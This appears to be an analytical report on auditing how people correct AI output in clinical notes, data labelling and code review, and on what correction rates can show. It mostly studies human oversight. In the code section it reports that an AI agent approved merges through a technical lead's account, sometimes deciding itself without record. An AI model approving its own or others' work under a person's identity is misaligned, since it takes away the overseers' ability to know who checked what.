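Some of the inaccuracies were serious, such as a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Other edits had little to do with AI errors. A neurosurgeon explained that insurers approve some operations only after a certain number of weeks of physical therapy, so the note has to say that the patient had it. Another doctor writes "low suspicion for lupus" rather than ruling it out, as legal protection in case the diagnosis changes.

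Billing edits are especially hard to audit because adding details about the severity of an illness can both make a note more complete and justify a higher charge. The hospital benefits financially whether or not those details are correct, so higher revenue is poor evidence that the edits made the notes more accurate.

Even for vocabulary, the right direction of change depends on the reader. Clinicians replaced "black stool" with "melena", the medical term, because other clinicians would read the note. One participant preferred plainer language in summaries for patients.

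### Heavy editing and the number of errors

Taylor and colleagues measured both errors and editing in a pilot at the University of California, Davis. The 31 participating physicians used an AI tool for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of these, invented content in 11.5%, and details that the AI had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. About 5% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it.

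The physicians found no problem, or only a negligible one, in 68% of the drafts they rated. In a different sample of 960 notes, physicians edited 85%. If both figures hold for the whole pilot, physicians edited at least 53% of all notes despite finding no more than a negligible problem in them.

Ear, nose and throat specialists gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they rated, but in the notes with editing data they changed a median of 34% of the words. Internal medicine physicians gave some drafts very low scores and changed a median of 9.5%. The pilot included only three ear, nose and throat specialists, with editing data for 21 notes, so their personal style may account for the whole difference. If so, that is a good reason not to use the amount of editing to measure how many errors a physician finds.

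In the pilot, the average share of words a physician changed ranged from 2% to 69%. Physicians left 15% of notes unedited, though many of those drafts may have needed no changes. Taylor and colleagues recommend watching trends in both heavily edited and unedited notes for early signs that physicians have become less vigilant. A sudden change in one physician's habits seems worth investigating, but a low average alone is weak evidence of inattention.

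### Why missing information is hard to catch

Human review removes many errors. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, a review of 57 studies, cite evidence that human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. They also report that consequential errors persisted in simulations, and that omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

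A doctor can see a wrong dose in the draft note and object to it. To catch an omission, the doctor has to remember the conversation or check a recording, then compare it with a fluent note that may seem complete. The kind of highlighting that Sarti and colleagues tested would help little with omissions, because it only marks words already in the draft.

Draft clinical notes often leave out negative answers. A doctor asks about several symptoms and the patient denies some of them, which may rule out a dangerous condition, but the draft mentions only the symptoms the patient has. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues that they often add the missing denials themselves. The note reads well without them, so a tired doctor could easily miss the omission.

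O'Kane and colleagues cite figures showing invented content in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences. Inventions were more likely than omissions to be classed as potentially causing major harm (44% compared with 16.7%). But a conversation usually contains far more sentences than the note. At these rates, an appointment with 200 spoken sentences and a 40-sentence note would have an average of about 1.2 major omissions and 0.3 major inventions.

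An edit log shows an omission only if someone caught it and inserted the missing text. When a doctor misses an omission, the edit distance for that passage is zero, the same as if the draft had been complete. Finding missed omissions requires the recording or transcript, so a hospital that deletes these soon after the appointment can no longer check for them.

### Telling repairs from preferences

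A repair corrects something false, missing or misleading in the draft. A preference edit replaces one acceptable version with another that the reviewer likes better. It is often hard to tell the two apart from the edit alone, as these examples from Guo and colleagues illustrate.

| Draft | Final note | Words edited | What an auditor needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| "due to" | "likely due to" | 1 | How certain the clinician was during the appointment |
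| "pain" | "myalgia" | 1 | Whether the pain was muscular, and who will read the note |
| "Keppra one pump BID" | "Keppra 500 mg BID" | 2 | Which dose of this epilepsy drug the clinician prescribed |
| "EEG not done" | Deleted | 3 | Whether the patient had the brain scan |

When a doctor adds "likely" to an AI-written note, the edit is a repair if the doctor said "possibly" and the AI turned this into a definite statement, which several clinicians complained about. The edit is closer to a preference if the doctor had no real doubt and adds "likely" to every note out of caution, but the log is identical in both cases.

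Measures of similarity in meaning can also miss important edits. Chakrabarty and colleagues used a similarity score to classify 70% of the writers' edits, excluding deletions, as preserving the meaning, though they call their cut-off somewhat arbitrary. Deleting "No" from a sentence leaves nearly all its words in place, so two versions with opposite meanings can still score as very similar.

Having several people edit the same draft independently is more useful. If all of them change the same phrase, the draft probably has a problem there. Sarti and colleagues created one set of highlights this way, marking a phrase as a minor error if two of three earlier translators had changed it and as a major error if all three had. Italian translators who saw these highlights left the fewest major errors of any group, although the Dutch results were much less encouraging.

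Editors can agree that a phrase needs fixing but disagree about how to fix it. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave three writers the same 50 paragraphs. In one paragraph, all three objected to "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One shortened it, another replaced it with a different image and the third deleted it. Changing the phrase looks like a repair, but how each writer changed it was largely a matter of taste. On average, one writer made 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the others made 6.0 and 6.3.

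An auditor using this method can also mistake the best corrections for preferences. Only half of the translators without highlights corrected the sentence with the missing "No". In a team of three, only one person could easily make that correction, and an auditor who discounted every change made by just one person would discount it too. For factual statements, someone should therefore check unusual edits against the source before dismissing them.

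The amount of editing partly reflects the quality of the draft. Chakrabarty and colleagues' writers averaged about ten edits on paragraphs they rated 2 out of 10 and between two and three on those they rated 10. But the correlation between edit distance and starting quality was only −0.31, so quality accounted for about a tenth of the variation in edit distance. The writers also rated the original after they had edited it, so some may have given a low score partly because they had just changed so much.

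Preference edits can be worth making. A note in the standard format is easier for the next doctor to use, and Chakrabarty and colleagues found that writers generally preferred AI-written paragraphs that other writers had edited over the unedited originals. But an auditor who wants to know whether reviewers catch errors should count preference edits separately, because they can easily outnumber the edits that fix errors. A hospital deciding whether an AI tool saves time should count both kinds, because both take doctors' time.

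## Corrections to labels proposed by a model

In pre-annotation, a model proposes labels for items, and people accept, change or delete them. Companies and researchers use the resulting labels to train models and as the correct answers when testing them. Corrections to labels are easier to count than edits to a clinical note, because people usually choose from a fixed list of categories.

### Flips, boundaries and categories

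Suppose a model marks 200 of 1,000 online comments as abusive and 800 as acceptable, and a reviewer changes 100 of these labels. A label-flip table compares the model's labels with the final ones.

| | Final label: abusive | Final label: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Model's label: abusive | 180 | 20 |
| Model's label: acceptable | 80 | 720 |

The size of the correction is the share of labels flipped, here 10%. Its direction is which category gains comments overall. The abusive category gains 80 comments and loses 20, so it grows from 200 to 260. If the reviewer had flipped 50 labels each way, the flip rate would still be 10%, but the category totals would stay the same.

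When a label marks an event in a video or an organ on a scan, the size of a correction also includes how far the boundary moves, and its direction is whether the marked region grows or shrinks. Hospitals sometimes use a coarser scale. In *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring*, reviewers judged that 16% of 396 sets of AI-drawn organ outlines needed no edits, 64% needed minor ones, and the rest needed moderate or major ones.

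### Editing around a suggestion

Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, asked 18 volunteers to label surveillance-style videos. The volunteers marked when each event began and ended, named it, and flagged it as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labelled five videos with a model's suggested segments already on the timeline and five without, making 180 sessions in all. Suggestions cut the average time per video by 23%, from 190 seconds to 146.

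The volunteers edited the suggestions heavily. The categories in the table overlap, because one segment can have several kinds of edit.

| What volunteers did | Share of suggested segments |
|---|---|
| Accepted it unchanged | 24.2% |
| Moved a boundary | 64.7% |
| Split or merged it | 56.8% |
| Relabelled it | 50.1% |
| Deleted it | 0% |

People also reversed the model's normal or abnormal flag 31.7% of the time. Gutiérrez and colleagues don't report how many reversals went in each direction, so the figure doesn't show whether people thought the model used the abnormal flag too often or too rarely.

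These volunteers clearly did not just accept the model's labels. But the researchers point out that editing doesn't rule out anchoring, because people may edit around the structure they were shown instead of building their own. Suppose a model divides a robbery into "man enters shop" and "man runs away". An annotator who would have marked a single event on a blank timeline might instead keep both segments, rename them and move the boundary between them by a second. The log would contain several corrections but no sign of the model's influence. In the experiment, volunteers moved boundaries by only a little over a second on average and never deleted a segment, though they often split or merged segments.

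Pairs of annotators also agreed more when they had suggestions (0.67 compared with 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). The increase is welcome if the suggestions only removed random differences in timing, but not if they suppressed real differences in interpretation. Gutiérrez and colleagues cautiously favour the timing explanation, because boundaries became more uniform while the variety of labels hardly changed.

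Their measure of variety can't resolve this, because it pools everyone's labels for a video. If two annotators each call half of a video abnormal, the variety is the same whether they choose the same half or opposite halves. The researchers also measured agreement in 25-second blocks, and differences of a second or two would rarely change a block's label. So the annotators may have converged on what was happening as well as when, although a difference this small could also be due to chance.

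### How far a suggestion pulls an answer

To measure anchoring, a researcher needs to know what the person would have answered without the suggestion. For numbers, a common measure is the weight of advice:

(final answer − own first answer) / (suggestion − own first answer)

If a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the pathologist ignored the AI and 1 if they adopted its figure.

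In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts make such estimates for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In a regression, the experts' own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.48 when the experts had only ten seconds and 0.41 when they had no time limit.

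These weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because no group repeated the task without AI. An expert's second estimate and the AI's estimate would both track the true percentage, so the regression would give the AI some weight even if every expert ignored it. If the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points, and all three estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 15, the regression would give the AI a weight of about 0.42 even if it had no influence. Real experts tend to repeat their own mistakes, which would lower that figure, but a study needs a control group to measure by how much.

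A suggestion can also improve a person's judgment. With AI, the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. However, they became worse at judging whether samples met the 25% threshold, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for DNA sequencing. In 67 of 560 judgments, an expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Of these changes, 29 were from wrong to right and 38 were from right to wrong. Some would probably have happened without AI too.

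### When assisted labels become the answer key

Suggestions can have a much larger effect when the right label is a matter of interpretation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran experiments with 410 crowdworkers. In the main one, people labelled 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. They could apply any of 20 labels, such as "getting back to normal". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4 as plain text, as text identified as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the form.

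The majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had picked when people saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, depending on how these were displayed. The suggestions didn't save time, but they changed the results a social scientist would report. The number of quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19 when people saw the suggestions as plain text.

Schroeder and colleagues then tested GPT-4 against the majority labels, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly applied labels and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Meta's Llama similarly scored 0.44 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen Llama's suggestions. GPT-4's answers were the same in both tests, and only the labels used to score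 them differed.

The assisted labels may be better in some respects, since a person choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook one. But a higher score against them isn't evidence of this, because the score would also rise if people copied the model's mistakes.

A company's test of a model is circular if it uses the same labels its reviewers corrected, because the model's apparent accuracy is then 100% minus the flip rate. Whatever its true accuracy, the model scores 90% if reviewers change 10% of the labels and 100% if they accept them all, so careless review makes it look better.

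Assisted labels can also determine which of two models scores higher in a comparison. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, studied two parsers, programs that label the grammatical structure of sentences. Trained students made three answer keys for the same 360 sentences by correcting either another student's labels or the output of one of the parsers.

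| Answer key made by correcting | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Another student's labels | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored nearly the same on the key that began with a student's labels, but each scored clearly higher than the other on the key that began with its own output. Each also gained a couple of points on the key that began with the other parser's output, so using a different model for the suggestions reduces the problem without removing it. Where the keys differed, students who didn't know where the labels came from tended to prefer the key that began with human labels.

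### Why agreement is a poor check

A shared suggestion can increase agreement between annotators, which researchers often use to judge labels, without making the labels more accurate. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two cancer specialists outlined the prostate on scans by hand and, two months later, corrected outlines drawn by AI. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap, the overlap between their outlines rose from 0.78 by hand to 0.89 with AI. Overlap with a reference outline agreed by a panel of experts fell from 0.85 to 0.81 for one specialist and from 0.83 to 0.80 for the other.

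The AI's own outlines scored 0.74, so the specialists' corrections improved them, even though both specialists did better starting from scratch. Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that the specialists may have trusted the AI too much (automation bias), or may have deliberately stopped correcting once an outline was good enough for treatment. The second explanation is plausible, because treatment plans made from the corrected outlines met the hospital's criteria.

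A model's suggestions don't always raise agreement among annotators. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech, annotators agreed with each other about as much when they saw a model's hints (0.59 on a scale that corrects for chance) as when they didn't (0.57). The researchers conclude that the hints had negligible influence. Strong anchoring would probably have raised agreement, so this result is some evidence for their view, but comparing the labels with the hints would have tested it more directly.

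### Two annotators with the same flip table

The label-flip table for the 1,000 comments could describe a very good annotator or a useless one. Suppose the model wrongly labeled 30 comments abusive and 120 acceptable. Nina corrects 100 of these 150 errors and changes nothing else. Omar flips a random 10% of the labels in each category. The table gives the results Omar would get on average.

| | Nina | Omar |
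|---|---|---|
| Flipped from abusive to acceptable | 20 | 20 |
| Flipped from acceptable to abusive | 80 | 80 |
| Model's apparent accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Errors corrected | 100 | 15 |
| Correct labels spoiled | 0 | 85 |
| Missed errors | 50 | 135 |
| True accuracy of final labels | 95% | 78% |

Nina and Omar make corrections of identical size and direction to the labels of a model that was 85% accurate. Nina's corrections raise accuracy by 10 percentage points, while Omar's, which are random, lower it by 7. With two categories, flipping a label is right only when the model was wrong, so random flips do more damage when the model is more accurate.

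An expert could tell Nina and Omar apart by checking 20 labels that each of them flipped, without knowing which label came from the model. All 20 of Nina's flips would be right, compared with about three of Omar's. Checking the labels they left unchanged is a less efficient way to tell them apart, because about 6% of Nina's and 15% of Omar's would be wrong. But it is the only way to find the errors they missed.

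If no expert is available, another annotator could label the comments without seeing the model's labels, since anchoring could make them side with the model against Nina. Someone who is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, would agree with about 90 of Nina's 100 flips and 22 of Omar's. Giving Nina and Omar the same comments again would also help, since Omar would repeat only about a tenth of his flips. But someone with a mistaken idea of what counts as abuse would repeat their flips too.

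The time spent on each comment might not help much in judging oversight. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. People spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not.

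The experiment also shows how much the choice of test errors matters. People caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors they had to understand the reporting rules to notice. An auditor who tested reviewers only with mistyped numbers would greatly overestimate their ability to catch errors.

Beck and colleagues required half of the participants to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants made fewer corrections, both necessary and unnecessary, and were no less accurate overall. The extra typing seems to discourage corrections, much as having to give a reason did for forecasters.

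### Judging before seeing the suggestion

One way to prevent anchoring is to record a person's own label before showing them the model's. If the person then gives a final answer, the log holds three labels for each item, and an auditor can count how often seeing the model's label changed the person's answer. If the right answer is known, the auditor can also count how often the change was an improvement. Asking for the final answer immediately avoids much of the random variation that a two-week gap allows, but people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given.

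The language-learning company Duolingo used a version of this design to label short sentences in 11 languages by what they reveal about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, *WhoSaidIt*, 2026). Annotators made their own judgments before seeing the model's. A senior expert then audited a random sample of labels and reviewed selected cases where the model and the annotator disagreed. The expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

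Annotators have good reason to consult the model eventually. Compared with the revised labels on a deliberately difficult set of sentences, Duolingo's earlier annotators rarely applied a label wrongly, but for most labels they missed many cases, often about half. They missed, for example, the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is a vegetarian. The model caught some of the missed cases.

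But reviewing disagreements can bring the circularity back. Each label in this project was a yes or a no, so every time the expert changed a disputed label, the new label matched the model's. Only the random audits would reveal errors that the annotator and the model shared. The final labels could therefore move closer to the model's even if every change was correct, which is a good reason to make the random audits large.

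The model also influenced which sentences were in the test. Duolingo used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to find sentences where Claude's predictions differed from the old labels. It deliberately included more of these sentences in the test, and later tested Claude on it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the possible circularity. This selection could have lowered Claude's score, because sentences that were difficult for Claude made up an unusually large share of the test. The project had no comparison group that saw suggestions first, so it doesn't show how much anchoring the design prevented.

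Judging first also loses most of the time that pre-annotation is supposed to save. A faster option is to hide the suggestions for a random share of items and compare their labels with those for the other items. This would reveal a shift like the one from 4 quotes to 19, but not which labels the model had influenced.

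## Changes made during review of AI-written code

Software teams usually have a log of how people correct AI-written code, because their code review tools save successive versions. They can also check whether the code later breaks.

### From first submission to merge

On GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, a programmer or an AI agent proposes a change by opening a pull request. It contains one or more commits, which are saved batches of edits. Reviewers can comment on the whole proposal or on particular lines, and the author, the agent or a reviewer can respond by adding commits. If the project's maintainers accept the result, they merge it into the main code.

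A pull request's record holds the first submission (the baseline output), the comments, the later commits and the merged version (the final output). But the first submission may differ from what the agent wrote, since developers can correct the code on their own computers before submitting it. They can also rewrite a pull request's history. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes less than three weeks of work at Bashi AI, a London startup, in which later changes cancelled 106 approvals. In 51 of those cases, the approved version was no longer in the pull request's history.

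The size of a correction is the number of lines or files that change after the first submission. Its direction can be whether the code grows or shrinks, becomes more or less complex, gains or loses tests, or handles errors more or less strictly. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) describes a case in which GitHub's agent Copilot made eight commits and a developer followed them with 19 more, fixing errors and tidying the style until the automated tests passed. The developer added 1,154 lines and deleted 1,126, so the correction came to 2,280 lines while the code grew by only 28.

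### What changed in 214 pull requests

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the first two months after its release. Maintainers merged 475 of them, and 214 of those (45.1%) changed between submission and merge. The typical revised pull request gained two commits. The later commits changed nearly as many lines as the first submission had (a median of 94%).

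The researchers read the later commits and sorted them by purpose. One pull request could have several.

| What the later commits included | Share of the 214 |
|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 47.7% |
| Documentation | 29.0% |
| Restructuring that leaves behaviour unchanged | 27.1% |
| Style | 23.4% |
| Housekeeping, such as version numbers | 21.0% |
| Tests | 16.4% |
| New features | 15.4% |
| Build settings | 14.0% |

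About a fifth of all merged pull requests (102 of 475) received a bug fix before the merge. Many of these fixes made error handling stricter. One, for example, made a failed file operation stop the program instead of only producing a warning. But a revision that adds a feature or changes a version number doesn't necessarily mean that anything was wrong with the agent's code.

Watanabe and colleagues conclude that human oversight remains essential, but revising code before merging it is normal, whoever wrote it. The same developers' ordinary pull requests in the same projects changed after submission 41.5% of the time, which isn't a statistically significant difference from the 45.1% for AI-written ones. The typical revision to the ordinary pull requests was also larger relative to the original (121%).

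### Who made the later commits

Watanabe and colleagues counted a pull request as revised if it had more than one commit, even if Claude wrote them all. Claude is listed as a co-author on 298 of the 873 later commits, across 88 of the 214 pull requests. If Claude marked all its work, between 27% and 45% of the merged pull requests had at least one later commit that people made without it.

Agents don't always mark their work. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), Copilot, Cognition's Devin and Google's Jules open pull requests from their own accounts, while Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and usually Cursor open them from the developer's account. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that fewer than 2% of Codex's commits carry any mark, so they left Codex out when they counted who wrote what. In merged pull requests from Copilot, Devin, Cursor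 and Claude Code, an average of 78.8% of the commits in each pull request carried an agent's mark, and 46% of the pull requests had at least one commit without one.

Cynthia and colleagues report a much lower figure. They counted a pull request as modified only if a developer added a commit after the agent's first submission, and found this in 1,653 of 6,819 accepted pull requests, or 24%. Their description of the method gives 4,339 modified pull requests, which doesn't fit their results. They included Codex, whose pull requests usually have only one commit, which may explain part of the gap. An auditor comparing two correction rates should first check that unmarked commits were counted the same way in both.

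Even perfectly accurate authorship marks would show only who wrote a commit, while oversight depends more on who noticed the problem. If a reviewer spots a missing check and tells the agent to add it, the reviewer deserves credit for the correction even though the agent wrote it. To identify these cases, an auditor has to match review comments to the commits that followed them.

Approval records also may not show whether a person made the decision. At Bashi AI, all 263 merges into the main code from 3 October to 16 October 2026, excluding automatic dependency updates, had an approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an AI agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision and sometimes it made the decision itself, but nobody recorded which. Manji now recommends giving agents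 their own accounts and counting only approvals from people.

### More discussion and fewer immediate changes

Comments might reveal human scrutiny that commits don't. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 projects. Conversations in which people reviewed AI-written code had 11.8% more comments on average than those about human-written code, which averaged 1.76. The difference is about one extra comment for every five conversations.

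The extra comments didn't always reflect closer scrutiny. In one conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes to a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one and then said it couldn't, and the conversation ran to 16 comments.

Only 17.5% of the conversations about AI-written code led to a related change straight after the reviewer's first comments, compared with 47.6% for human-written code. The 17.5% excludes any fixes made after an agent replied, so the gap alone doesn't establish that people's comments on AI-written code achieve much less. About two-thirds of the conversations about AI-written code continued with a reply from an agent, while nearly all of those about human-written code ended after the first comments. Of the third of conversations about AI-written code that ended there, roughly half ended with a change, about the same as for human-written code.

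Two other features of the study complicate the comparison. Zhong and colleagues recorded no change if maintainers never merged the pull request, even if the agent had responded well to the comment. They also identified AI-written code by the account that submitted it, so the human-written group probably includes a lot of code written by Claude Code and Codex.

The study also compares human and AI reviewers, mostly on code from human accounts. Both can suggest replacement code for the lines under discussion. Developers adopted 56.5% of 25,673 such suggestions from people and 16.6% of 88,011 from AI agents. Each group therefore supplied about 14,500 adopted suggestions, but developers had to deal with far more unhelpful ones from the agents.

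A suggestion can be useful even if nobody adopts it. Zhong and colleagues looked at 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases, but in 24.0% the developer fixed the problem differently. Most comments that start an AI review get no reply, so this sample may not represent the suggestions that developers ignored.

### Why size and complexity are weak measures of value

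Zhong and colleagues measured 111 properties of the code before and after 8,985 adopted suggestions. Nine differed significantly between human and AI suggestions, and all nine concerned size or complexity. The main complexity measure was cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program and rises by one with each simple "if".

AI suggestions added an average of 0.24 lines of code, and human suggestions added 0.09. AI suggestions added about one path through the code for every 23 adopted, while human suggestions removed one for every 16. The researchers advise checking AI suggestions carefully so that they don't make code harder to maintain. The advice is sensible, but these averages are too small to support it strongly.

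Larger differences wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose reviewers make four changes to an online shop's software.

| Change | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a check for an empty basket | +2 | +1 | Prevents a crash |
| Deletes a check that a refund is no larger than the payment | −2 | −1 | Lets customers claim too much |
| Replaces "more than $50" with "at least $50" | 1 edited | 0 | Gives $50 orders the discount the shop advertised |
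| Renames a variable on 40 lines | 40 edited | 0 | Makes the code slightly easier to read |

The only harmful change makes the code shorter and simpler. The largest change is the least important, and one of the useful changes would barely show up in a measure of either size or direction.

Counts of the problems that automatic checkers find can mislead unless the analyst adjusts for the amount of code changed. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran such a checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes by AI agents. Some agents seemed to introduce many more problems than others, but the differences largely disappeared when the researchers divided by the amount of code changed. Similarly, a reviewer who adds a long set of tests could look careless because they added more code.

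Complexity may be more useful as a sign that a change was hard to review. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. They accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Whether the label named a person or an AI as the author made no detectable difference.

### Later defects, reverts and surviving code

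A more direct test is whether the merged code works, but this requires linking each later defect to the change that caused it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues first looked for any bug fix that touched the same file within 30 days of a merge, and found one for 22.9% of the agents' pull requests. People and a language model then checked whether the fix repaired something the pull request had introduced, which lowered the figure to 4.5%. Without this check, the estimated defect rate would have been about five times too high.

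In the same projects over the same period, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This comparison includes only defects that reviewers missed, so it doesn't measure what reviewers contributed.

The study also tested whether activity before the merge predicted later fixes. The table compares agents' pull requests within the same project, adjusting for the number of files.

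| Ten times as many | Odds of a later fix |
|---|---|
| Commits | 6.1 times as high |
| Review comments and other review entries | 2.4 times as high |
| Lines changed after the first submission | 1.3 times as high |

Corrections probably didn't cause these defects, since difficult tasks tend to need more rounds of work and to leave more mistakes. But the figures are a good reason not to assume a heavily revised pull request is safer than a lightly revised one.

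When the researchers pooled all the projects, the pattern for review entries reversed, and pull requests that later needed a fix had slightly fewer comments and other entries. A company could likewise reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it combines the logs of several teams or compares pull requests within each team.

Value added is easier to measure for code than for most other AI output, because an analyst can often run both the first submission and the merged version. Running the same tests on both, including tests developers later wrote for bugs that users reported, would show which defects the corrections removed and which they introduced. It would still miss any problem that nobody has found or written a test for.

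Reverts can add to this evidence. A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one, so it is usually a stronger sign of trouble than an ordinary edit. But teams sometimes revert sound code to postpone a release, and they often repair faulty code instead of removing it.

Code survival, the time that lines remain unchanged after a merge, can be measured for every merged pull request but is hard to interpret. Developers rewrite good code when a product grows, and bad code can survive for years if nobody uses it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) compared agents' code with human code in 215 projects and found that developers did not modify the agents' code sooner. Other researchers have reached different conclusions.

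Much of the disagreement may come from the method of analysis. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed code from the same 215 projects in 88 ways. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 did when they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together. A single decision to clean up code can rewrite thousands of lines, so it shouldn't count as thousands of separate judgements of the code.

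Code from agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. The choice of method changed the size of this difference but almost never its direction. These results do not yet test reviewers, because that would require comparing the lines reviewers corrected with similar lines they left alone.

### Pull requests with no recorded human review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted who reviewed 33,596 pull requests from AI agents in popular projects. The shares below come from those counts.

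| Recorded reviewers | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| AI agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| People and AI agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

84.1% of the pull requests have no recorded human review. By the paper's counts, people and agents both took part in 31.1% of the reviewed pull requests. The paper's text gives 40.34%, but that figure would make the three groups of reviewers add up to 109%. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite 61.4% as the share of pull requests without human review, but that is the share with no recorded review of any kind.

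Reviewers don't seem to neglect AI-written code in particular. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's received at least some human review. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix the formatting, compared with 2% of human comments on other people's pull requests.

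These figures can overstate human scrutiny, because Duma and colleagues' broadest category of human comment includes "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) as well as detailed criticism. They can also understate it, because a maintainer who reads every line, runs the program and merges the code without comment leaves the same record as one who merges it unread. This is one reason an absence of corrections is hard to interpret.

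Review work that leaves no record may be especially common with AI-written code. In the survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 55.2% said reasoning through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve an AI-written pull request, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. They also gave higher priority to running AI-written code on their own computers than human-written code. Neither activity leaves a trace on GitHub unless the reviewer mentions it.

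## What the frequency of corrections can and cannot show

The correction rate includes both necessary and unnecessary changes but not missed errors, so two review processes can have nearly the same rate even if one misses many more errors.

### One rate and three unknowns

Let p be the share of baseline outputs that contain an error, H the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and F the share of correct outputs that reviewers change anyway. Assume for now that reviewers fully repair every error they catch. Then

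correction rate = pH + (1 − p)F

The first part is the errors caught and the second is the unnecessary changes. Missed errors make up p(1 − H) of all outputs. The table compares two invented processes.

| | Process 1 | Process 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with an error (p) | 5% | 20% |
| Errors caught (H) | 80% | 20% |
| Correct outputs changed (F) | 2% | 2% |
| Correction rate | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| Share of corrections that are justified | 68% | 71% |
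| Missed errors, as a share of all outputs | 1% | 16% |

The second process misses sixteen times as many errors, but the logs look almost the same. Checking whether the corrections were justified doesn't reveal this difference either, since the second process does slightly better on that test.

A longer log would measure the correction rate more precisely, but it would still be one equation with three unknowns. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the standard solution, which dates from 1978. Applied to corrections, it is

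p = (correction rate − F) / (H − F)

An auditor who has measured H and F separately can therefore calculate the system's error rate, which for the second process is 3.6% divided by 18%, or 20%. The formula fails if H equals F, because reviewers who change wrong and correct outputs equally often have the same correction rate whatever the error rate. The share of corrections that are justified is pH divided by the correction rate. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calculates the share of positive test results that are true in the same way.

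A low correction rate can show that reviewers are missing errors if someone has measured the system's error rate independently. If 10% of outputs contain errors and reviewers change only 3% of outputs, they leave at least 70% of the faulty ones unchanged. A high rate is less informative, since even the food manufacturer's 91% doesn't show that planners caught the forecasts that most needed changing.

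### Checking what reviewers left alone

One way to find H is to have an expert review a random sample of unchanged outputs. About 1% of the unchanged outputs in the first process contain errors, compared with 17% in the second. In a sample of 200, the expert would find about two errors in the first process and 34 in the second, which is enough to tell the two processes apart.

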